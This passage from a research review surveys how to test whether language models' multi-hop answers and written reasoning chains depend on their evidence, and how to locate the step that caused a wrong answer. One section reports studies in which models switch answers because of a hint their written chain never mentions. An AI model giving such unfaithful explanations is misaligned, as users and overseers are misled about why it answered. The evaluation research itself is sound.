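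It's less clear what the wider spread measures. The new long-text questions resemble the old ones only in style, and their wrong options are the ends of competing paths, so an easily distracted model would do badly even if it could combine facts well. In the MuSiQue version, 64.3–69.5% of the wrong answers were exactly the end of a competing path. The BNR on the long texts is very high, at 96.5–98.1%, but Tao and colleagues measured it for only three models, which had answered between 26.9% and 41.2% of the questions correctly, so it covers at most 89 questions per model.

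A drop in accuracy alone would not have shown greater dependence on the evidence. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 62.6% to 17.8% on rebuilt versions of 353 MuSiQue questions. Tao and colleagues did not measure its BNR, so it may have relied on shortcuts to answer the original questions, or the rebuilt ones may have been too hard for it.

### Reading a low or a high rate

A model can have a low BNR even if it follows the intended steps. Suppose that one passage gives Valdor's home country as Spain and another gives Spain's currency as the euro. If the evaluator removes the second passage, most models will still answer correctly, because their training data included Spain's currency. They may still have used the first passage to identify Spain, as intended.

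If the evaluator removes the first passage instead and the model still answers "the euro", it may be guessing from Valdor's name. But if a third passage mentions that she grew up in Seville and never lived abroad, the model still has sound evidence for Spain and would be wrong to change its answer.

The BNR treats all these cases alike, because it measures dependence on particular pieces of text. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model used Spain needs further tests. Asking the question without any passages shows whether the model remembers the answer, and asking about each fact separately shows which steps it could have filled in from memory.

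*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) includes such tests in WebDetective, a benchmark for systems that search Wikipedia. If a system skips a page on the reference path, the evaluators ask the model to complete a sentence with the missing fact. If the model remembers the fact, it counts toward the system's evidence. The evaluators also accept other routes. One question is about the compilation album that contains a Belle and Sebastian song. The reference path goes through the single on which the song first appeared, but a system can also find the album in the band's discography.

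WebDetective includes a question only if a strong model, Qwen3-235B, answered it correctly with all the evidence and failed whenever one piece was missing. Every piece was therefore necessary for that model, but a model that has memorized more facts might not need them all.

Long documents often repeat information. Tao and colleagues deleted a random fifth of the text from LongBench v2 questions, three times per question. If each right answer had depended on a single place in the text, only 51.2% (0.8³) would have survived all three deletions, but between 75.3% and 81.7% did. The models could have found the same information elsewhere in the text or answered from memory.

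A high BNR is easier to over-interpret. In the museum example, a model might choose the museum whose surrounding passages share the most words with the question. Removing any of those passages could change its answer to the West Museum, so the answer would depend on all of them even though the model never identified which manuscript the son wrote. A model that gave no answer whenever a passage was missing would score 100%, however it had reached its original answers. Tao and colleagues state that the BNR does not measure "whether the model internally used that hop".

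### Altering a written step

The second test applies to models that write out their reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried two forms of it on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one, they cut the chain short and asked for the answer immediately. In the other, they replaced a sentence in the chain with a mistaken one and let the model write the rest before answering.

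In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model originally gave the correct share of people with at least four, 7.2%. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in a reasoning step, the model calculated 6%. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%, which shows that the altered step influenced its answer.

This influence varied a lot between tasks. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra problems. The model already got 82–96% of the science questions right without a chain, but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it probably relied on the chain more where it needed help. However, greater dependence didn't always mean greater benefit. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, ranked second to algebra in how much the answers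 depended on the chain, but the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a larger version of the test on three open-weight models:

1. They took questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps.
2. They altered one step, for example by changing a number or asserting a wrong answer with confidence.
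3. They deleted everything after that step and made the model continue.

The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer, in percent. GSM8K contains maths word problems, MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
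| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma's ordinary accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%. Jia and Mu conclude that a model depends more on its written steps when a task is hard for it. The best evidence comes from within MMLU, where all questions have the same format and the kinds of edits were the same. Gemma gave wrong answers after 7.5% of the edits in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

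The difference between the sets is probably smaller than it appears in the table. People checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that the model had followed the altered step in none of the GSM8K cases, 15% of the MMLU cases and 24% of the BBH cases. The automatic labels had given 44% for the same BBH cases. Many of the disputed answers were words or option letters that the scoring program had wrongly marked as incorrect.

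Jia and Mu also report that difficulty matters far more than the type of edit, accounting for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains. But on the multistep arithmetic problems in BBH, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while adding misleading text did so only 18.6% of the time. So an edit that doesn't change the calculation can make a model look much less dependent on its steps than it is.

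An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the altered step or may have noticed the error and corrected it. Only the first would suggest that the answer didn't depend on the written chain. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the unchanged cases into these two groups, and the share it classified as ignored ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording of its instructions. Two human annotators largely agreed with each other and classified more cases as ignored than the language model had under the original instructions.

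Models trained to reason at length often seem to recover from edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of nine such models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They used maths, science and logic problems that all nine had answered correctly, and sampled eight continuations after each edit. In most cases, the majority of continuations were still correct for nearly every problem. Edits near the start of the chain were more harmful, and larger models recovered better.

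Recovering from random characters, unrelated text and false statements sometimes made the reasoning more than three times as long. The models often expressed doubt, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", before returning to a correct path. An evaluator who compared only the final answers would conclude that the edits had no effect.

By contrast, rewording the chain without changing its meaning shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy, apparently because the reworded chains contained fewer expressions of doubt. An answer can therefore change even when every step still makes the same claim. A test that alters a step should include a reworded version as a control, much as Tao and colleagues use the deletion of unrelated text.

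Models may also notice that someone has tampered with their reasoning and react to that. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) gives an example in which Kimi identified a sentence about the Amazon rainforest as an insertion into a statistics problem and still gave the right answer. The experiment measures how a model responds to a step it did not write, which may differ from how it uses its own steps. The models tested were also mostly small, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to frontier models. The larger models recovered better, however, which suggests that unchanged answers will be even more common in frontier models.

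### Whether validity or faithfulness matters more

Researchers call a written chain faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Altering the steps tests whether the answer depends on them, which is one part of faithfulness. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring both faithfulness and validity, but argue that validity most directly supports claims about reasoning ability. In their view, faithfulness has more to do with the quality of an explanation.

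They argue, in part, that most problems have many possible solutions, and that a score for the final answer can't distinguish a system that constructs sound steps from one that exploits a shortcut. They add that people use the steps themselves, for example in teaching or when a model operates other software, so one wrong step can do harm even if the final answer is right. They prefer mechanical checks, such as verifying the arithmetic or replaying an agent's actions, and treat another model's judgement as weaker evidence.

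Checking validity works well when the chain itself is what the user needs. A valid proof is useful to a mathematician however the model found it. The check is less effective at ruling out shortcuts, because a model can take a shortcut to the answer and write a valid chain alongside it. A sound chain on one question therefore doesn't show that the model will use one on the next. The model that guesses from Valdor's name would pass a validity check on every Spanish painter but might fail on a Mexican one.

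Faithfulness also matters to people who want an explanation. Lanham and colleagues point out that in fields such as medicine, users need to know why a model gave an output before they can decide how far to trust it. They can't learn this from a valid chain that played no part in the answer, and such a chain could make them trust the answer too much.

Evidence from inside models supports this concern. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran five open-weight models on each question twice, once answering directly and once with a written chain. They identified the internal features, similar to those that Lindsey and colleagues traced, that were active in both runs at the point of answering. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how much less likely the answer became:

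Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

Removing the shared features lowered the probability almost as much as removing an equal number of the most active features, while removing random other features had almost no effect. But overlap between the runs barely predicted the size of the drop. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median drop 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some features that mattered to the answer corresponded to nothing in the written chain. So a chain can seem to match the model's internal concepts and still be a poor guide to what produced the answer.

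The experiment does not test individual written steps, because Wang and colleagues left the text of the chain unchanged. Both runs contain the question, so some of the shared features may come from the question rather than the reasoning. The study also covers only cases where the model gave the same answer with and without a chain, which are the cases where it needed the chain least.

Researchers also disagree about how much a faithful chain has to include. A common test adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is A. If the model switches to A without mentioning the hint, the evaluator counts the chain as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied this test to three small models and found that in every setting, at least 80% of the chains failed. When they replaced each failed chain with an ellipsis,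 more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The answers that changed had depended on the chain even though it left out the hint, so they argue that such chains may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

They also sampled more chains per question. With the professor's hint, one model mentioned it in at least one of 16 chains about 90% of the time. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra samples made little difference for less conspicuous hints. Zaman and Srivastava take the improvement as a sign that a single chain often omits things for lack of space. But a mention in one chain out of 16 doesn't make the other 15 more informative, and a user normally sees only one.

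## Locating the step that caused a wrong answer

Error attribution means finding the step that made a final answer wrong. This is harder than finding a false step, because a false step may not have contributed to the wrong answer, or may be false only because its input was false.

Suppose a question asks which river runs through the capital of Inés Valdor's home country. The correct chain goes from Spain to Madrid to the Manzanares. A model goes through Portugal and Lisbon instead, and answers "the Tagus". An evaluator who has the correct value for every hop can run three tests:

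1. Ask each hop alone, with the correct input. For the second hop, this means asking for the capital of Spain.
2. Run the chain on the model's own outputs, so that each hop starts from whatever the model found before it.
3. Replace the result of one hop with the correct value and let the model redo everything after it. Repeat this for each hop.

| Hop | Result alone, with correct input | Result in the chain | Final answer after correcting this hop |
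|---|---|---|---|
| Home country | Portugal | Portugal | Manzanares |
| Capital | Madrid | Lisbon | Manzanares |
| River | Manzanares | Tagus | Manzanares |

The home country is the first step the model gets wrong, and the only one it gets wrong when given a correct input. The model can name the capital of Spain, so it answered "Lisbon" only because it had identified the home country as Portugal.

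Correcting any of the three hops restores the answer, trivially so for the river, because the river is the answer. The third test therefore can't identify the faulty hop without the first. The evaluator should look for a hop that fails with a correct input and whose correction restores the answer. A second attempt sometimes succeeds without any correction, so each correction also needs a control in which the evaluator puts the model's own result back and reruns the remaining hops.

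When scores fall along a chain, the cause is ambiguous for the same reason. For example, CLMPT did worse on the second variable than on the first, but the second hop could be harder, or errors from the first hop could have affected it.

### Four-hop questions with an answer for every hop

In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the first two tests on 967 four-hop questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 extend two-hop questions from MuSiQue with facts from a knowledge graph. At least one hop in each question requires arithmetic, counting or a similar calculation. Ten trained students then spent about 300 hours checking 1,172 candidate questions, correcting faults and rejecting inadequate questions.

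One question asks about the home country of the author of *Candida*. Which political party there was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a 3-member committee from 7 candidates? The four hops are:

1. The author of *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. There are 35 possible committees.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, in 1933, is Fine Gael.

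Each hop is also a separate question with four options, and the last hop has the same options as the full question. Here they are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin. The table shows three models' accuracy in percent. For the single hops, the models received the correct answers to the earlier hops.

| Model | Written reasoning | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
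| GPT-5.4 | no | 85.63 | 86.97 | 84.80 | 66.08 | 49.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 93.80 | 95.66 | 92.66 | 79.63 | 70.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 90.59 | 88.31 | 87.49 | 68.46 | 55.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 93.59 | 95.86 | 93.38 | 80.14 | 73.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | no | 89.35 | 87.38 | 86.04 | 66.18 | 44.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | yes | 94.42 | 96.28 | 91.73 | 78.39 | 72.60 |

The last hop is the hardest in every row, although no earlier error could have affected it. One likely reason is that it often combines two earlier results. In the *Candida* question, the model has to use both Ireland and 35, do a subtraction and recall when several parties were founded.

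Gu and colleagues then made the models work from their own earlier answers, leaving out hops that need no earlier answer, such as the committee count. When the models wrote no reasoning, their average error rate on the last hop was 33.0%, 4.7 points higher than with correct inputs. About 86% of the errors on that hop (28.3/33.0) therefore come from its own difficulty, and the rest from earlier mistakes.

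The multiple-choice format probably hides some error propagation, though. Suppose a model wrongly decides that Shaw was a citizen of the United Kingdom. In the last hop, it would then look for a British party founded in 1933, but the options are Irish parties, so it can still pick Fine Gael by its date. If GPT-5.4's errors were independent, 37% of its chains without written reasoning would contain a mistake before the last hop. A rise of only 4.7 points therefore suggests that most of these mistakes didn't make the final answer wrong. Earlier errors might matter more in free answers, where the model has no options to choose from.

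### Correct hops and a wrong answer

The same study also shows that a model can answer every hop correctly and still get the full question wrong. Gu and colleagues grouped the questions by how many single hops a model got wrong. When the model got all four right, it answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time without written reasoning. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 points in this group, but made almost no difference (−0.7 points) when three hops were wrong.

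No single step is to blame for these failures. When the evaluator asks the hops one at a time, someone else has already divided the question into parts and put them in order. In the full question the model has to do this itself, and without written reasoning it also has to keep the intermediate results in its hidden states. CaKE addressed a similar problem in models that knew two facts but didn't combine them. (A few of the 40% may be questions where the model had guessed a single hop correctly.)

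*Dittany* (2026), which repairs systems made up of several agents, describes a different kind of joining failure. One agent books accommodation and another books transport. Each booking is valid, so a checker that looks at one result at a time will pass both, but together they exceed the traveller's budget.

A step can also be missing. Yadav and colleagues had a category for chains whose hops are all correct but too few. An evaluator who has to blame one written step in any of these cases will pick one that didn't cause the error, so the labelling scheme needs a "no single step" option.

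### The product of the step accuracies

It's tempting to predict a model's accuracy on the full question by multiplying its accuracies on the hops. For GPT-5.4 with written reasoning, this gives

0.9380 × 0.9566 × 0.9266 × 0.7963 ≈ 0.662

The model actually answered 70.84% of the full questions correctly. The excess is 4.6 points, or about 45 questions, and at least three things could explain it.

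It could be guessing. The first three hops multiply to 83.1%, so in the other 16.9% of cases the model would make a mistake before the last hop. If it then picked one of the four options at random, it would be right a quarter of the time:

0.662 + 0.169 × 0.25 ≈ 0.704

That is nearly the whole excess. (The 79.63% for the last hop already includes lucky guesses on that hop, so they don't need to be added again.)

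The product assumes that errors on different hops are independent, but they could also be correlated. For example, a model that knows little about Irish history may get several hops of the same question wrong. If errors cluster like this, more questions have every hop right. Given the four accuracies, the share of such questions could be anywhere from 61.8%, if no two errors fall on the same question, to 79.6%, if every earlier error falls on a question where the last hop is also wrong. The observed 70.84% is well inside this range, so clustering could account for it without any guessing.

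Or the model could be taking shortcuts. In the *Candida* question, the options show that the country is Ireland, so the model can skip the first two hops.

These explanations predict different results:

- To test for correlated errors, count the questions on which GPT-5.4 got all four hops right. This needs no new runs. If the share is about 66%, clustering is not the explanation.
- To test for guessing, take the questions with at least one failed hop that the model still answered correctly, and repeat them several times with the options in a different order. Random guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, while a shortcut should usually lead to the same answer.
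- To test for shortcuts, change the question. If the model still answers "Fine Gael" when the question no longer mentions *Candida*, it didn't need the first two hops. With 8 candidates instead of 7, there are 56 committees, and the right answer becomes the Labour Party, founded in 1912. A model that used the committee count should switch.

The product also ignores failures to join correct hops, which lower the score. With written reasoning, the models averaged about 82% on questions where every hop was right. If this holds for GPT-5.4 and its errors are independent, those questions contribute only about 54 points (0.66 × 0.82). To get the remaining 17 points, the model would need about 49% accuracy on the 34% of questions with at least one failed hop, twice what guessing would achieve. The guessing calculation may therefore match the observed score only because it leaves out two effects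 that roughly cancel. A match between the product and the observed score would be equally weak evidence that a model is reasoning hop by hop.

### Benchmarks for finding the first error

Most work on locating errors in written reasoning aims to find only the first error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems, written by twelve language models. Experts marked the earliest step with an error or recorded that there was none. They did not label later steps because it is often unclear what counts as correct after an error. If a solution gives x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid even though its values are wrong.

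Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the hardest cases. The score balances two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

E is the share of faulty solutions for which a model identifies the exact step at fault, and C is the share of sound solutions it marks as error-free.

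In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 on ProcessBench and o1-mini scored 87.9. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge and first tested it on 200 solutions from the two easier parts of the benchmark. Opus found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and passed 97 of 100 sound ones, for an F1 of about 90.6. Since o1-mini had already averaged about 91 on those two parts, scores there seem to have reached the limit set by the experts' labels, though the sample is small. Opus was within one step of the experts in 94 of the 100 faulty solutions, so many of its misses may be disagreements about where an error begins.

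Scores are lower on harder material. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. GPT-5 was the best judge, scoring 85.8 for labelling every step but 69.7 for finding the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, found a similar gap between labelling steps and finding the first error. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, correctly judged 81.6% of steps but located the first error 65.8% of the time.

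There is less evidence for multi-hop questions. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) used MoreHopQA, a multi-hop benchmark, to test whether confidence scores can separate the first wrong step from correct ones. P(true), a common score based on the probability a model assigns to its own statement being true, had an AUC of 0.51 or 0.52 for all three models, barely above the chance level of 0.5. A model's confidence in its own steps, at least as measured by P(true), is therefore little help in finding where a chain went wrong.

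The benchmarks treat inherited errors differently, which makes their per-step scores hard to compare. Pandit and colleagues mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, as olympiad graders might. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark about reasoning from sound recordings, accepts a step that only restates the current position. It marks a step wrong if the step uses a false premise to advance the argument, and gives it the same error type as the original mistake. For example, if a model wrongly hears a dog bark and later chooses an answer because of it, both steps get the label for a sound that isn't there. Sharing the label is more useful for attribution, because a reader can trace the second error back to the first.

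Judges also need to see the steps that come after the one they are checking. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, found that a judge without access to later steps located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases and named the wrong step in 37.6%. When it was shown the later steps, it named the wrong step in 15.7%. Much of the improvement came from cases where the judge had mistaken a detour for the first error because it looked flawed until later reasoning used and confirmed it. Real errors can also be harmless if the model corrects them later, so *InT* (2026) looks for the first error that the rest of the solution never corrects.

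Even a correctly located first error may not be what made the answer wrong. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Opus 5.5 judged that 2,017 solutions written by four smaller models contained an error. The final answer was still right in 231 of them, or 11%. Opus makes mistakes, so some of these errors may not be real.

### Testing a diagnosis by repair

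To find out whether an error mattered, the evaluator has to correct it and rerun the rest. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turned this into a benchmark. Their tasks come from a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. They collected 62 runs that ended in failure and rarely succeeded when restarted, with an average length of 66 steps. A second model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action. The benchmark then does the following:

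1. It restores the shop to its exact state before the chosen step.
2. It carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues on its own. It does this five times.
3. It does the same five more times with the agent's original action, as a control.

repair score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

As a control, Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and replayed the original action, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, an evaluator would have counted all these successes as repairs.

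Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, at 51.3 points, but no two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired. In one of the other runs, the agent had issued a customer's refunds but had not sent the required email correctly. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with the original email. Two others went back nine steps to look up an order, which worked in three of five attempts, compared with none in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund, and the agent then failed every time, although it had succeeded in three of five attempts with the original refund.

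Many earlier benchmarks for agents score a diagnosis by whether it names the step that annotators chose. A diagnosis can score well this way without finding the cause of the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they examined. In their own collection of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step, after which success was no longer possible, in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up while the task could still be completed. By contrast, Canale and Soulis found that forcing one of their better models, GPT-6.1 Sol, to choose the last step lowered its repair score by 17.1 points.

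Models also rank differently on agreement with a label than on success at repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the step favoured by the other models on 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but came eighth in repair.

Repair is a limited test of where an error lies. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failed solutions by a model that solved 27.8% of its problems on average. Only 32.9% of the failures contained a false equation that a checker could locate, and in about half of those the false equation was the first step. That leaves at most 16% of the failures with a sound beginning worth keeping. Retrying with a diagnosis of the error fixed 18.5% of the failures, but an ordinary retry fixed 15.1%, so most of the apparent repairs would have happened without the diagnosis.

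The content of the correction also matters. In SAFE, Kwon and colleagues compared feedback that only explains an error with feedback that only suggests how to fix it. Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.9% accuracy with explanations and 85.4% with suggestions. Suggestions are worse for locating errors, however, because a helpful one may also contain information that the model needs for later hops. In an attribution test, the replacement should therefore contain only the correct result of one hop. Canale and Soulis remove free-text explanations from the replacement action for this reason.

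The same model should also continue the chain after the correction. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites a finding that when a stronger model judged whether a change would help a weaker one, its judgement matched the weaker model's reruns only 66–72% of the time.

### Several errors and several repairs

Two errors can cancel and produce a correct answer. Suppose a model counts 34 committees in the *Candida* question instead of 35 and also dates the founding of Fine Gael to 1934 instead of 1933. Subtracting 34 from 1968 gives 1934, so the model correctly answers "Fine Gael". If the evaluator corrects only the count, the subtraction gives 1933, which matches none of the model's founding dates. The model may then switch to a wrong answer, which makes the correction look harmful. Repair tests normally start from wrong answers and would not include this question, so finding the two errors requires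 checking whether each step is true.

Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on grade-school problems and 51.8% of those on the hardest problems. They don't report how many of these solutions had errors that cancelled out. In a longer chain, the first two errors could cancel and a third could make the answer wrong, in which case the first wrong step would not be the cause.

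An early error can also hide a later one. Suppose the model that places Valdor in Portugal would also name Barcelona as the capital of Spain. Its written chain doesn't show this second error because it never reaches Spain. After the evaluator corrects the country, the model continues to Barcelona and gives another wrong river. Asking about each hop separately would reveal both errors, whereas the failed repair alone might suggest that the country was not at fault.

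In a simple chain like this one, a single replacement is still enough. Correcting the capital to Madrid gives the right river. When two branches meet, correcting the answer may take two replacements. Suppose a model answering the *Candida* question without options arrives at the United Kingdom and at 210 committees, because it counted the same people in a different order as a new committee. Correcting only the count makes it look for a British party founded in 1933, while correcting only the country makes it look for an Irish party founded in 1758. It needs both corrections to reach Fine Gael, so replacing one step at a time would find no cause.

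Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, therefore look for every minimal set of corrections that restores the answer. If u and v are two steps, the possible results include

{ {u, v} }: both corrections are necessary

{ {u}, {v} }: either correction is enough

Ranking steps by blame can't show this difference, because u and v would rank equally in both cases. In a small test with 24 arithmetic problems and four cooperating agents, replacing one message at a time identified none of the eight cases that needed two corrections. The proposed method, which also tries pairs, identified all eight. It needed an average of 10 model calls per problem, compared with 21 for trying every message and every pair.

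The method needs the correct replacements in advance and an accurate map of which steps feed into which. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the links in simulated problems, the share of problems for which the method found exactly the right sets fell from 100% to 55%. The method also covers only pairs on separate branches.

When several corrections each suffice, researchers use different rules to choose one:

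- *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) picks the step that introduced the error over steps that passed it on or exposed it.
- *CausalFlow* (2026) picks the correction that changes the least text.
- Causal Agent Replay, according to *Repairs for Whom?*, picks the latest step with a significant effect.

For the question about Valdor, the first rule would identify the home country as the cause and the last would identify the river. Both fit the experiment, since correcting either one restores the answer, but they serve different purposes. Someone who wants to improve the model needs to know that it has the wrong country for Valdor, while someone who only wants to fix this answer can correct any of the three hops. An evaluator can report every correction that restores the answer and mark the hops that fail even with correct inputs, so readers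 can choose for themselves.
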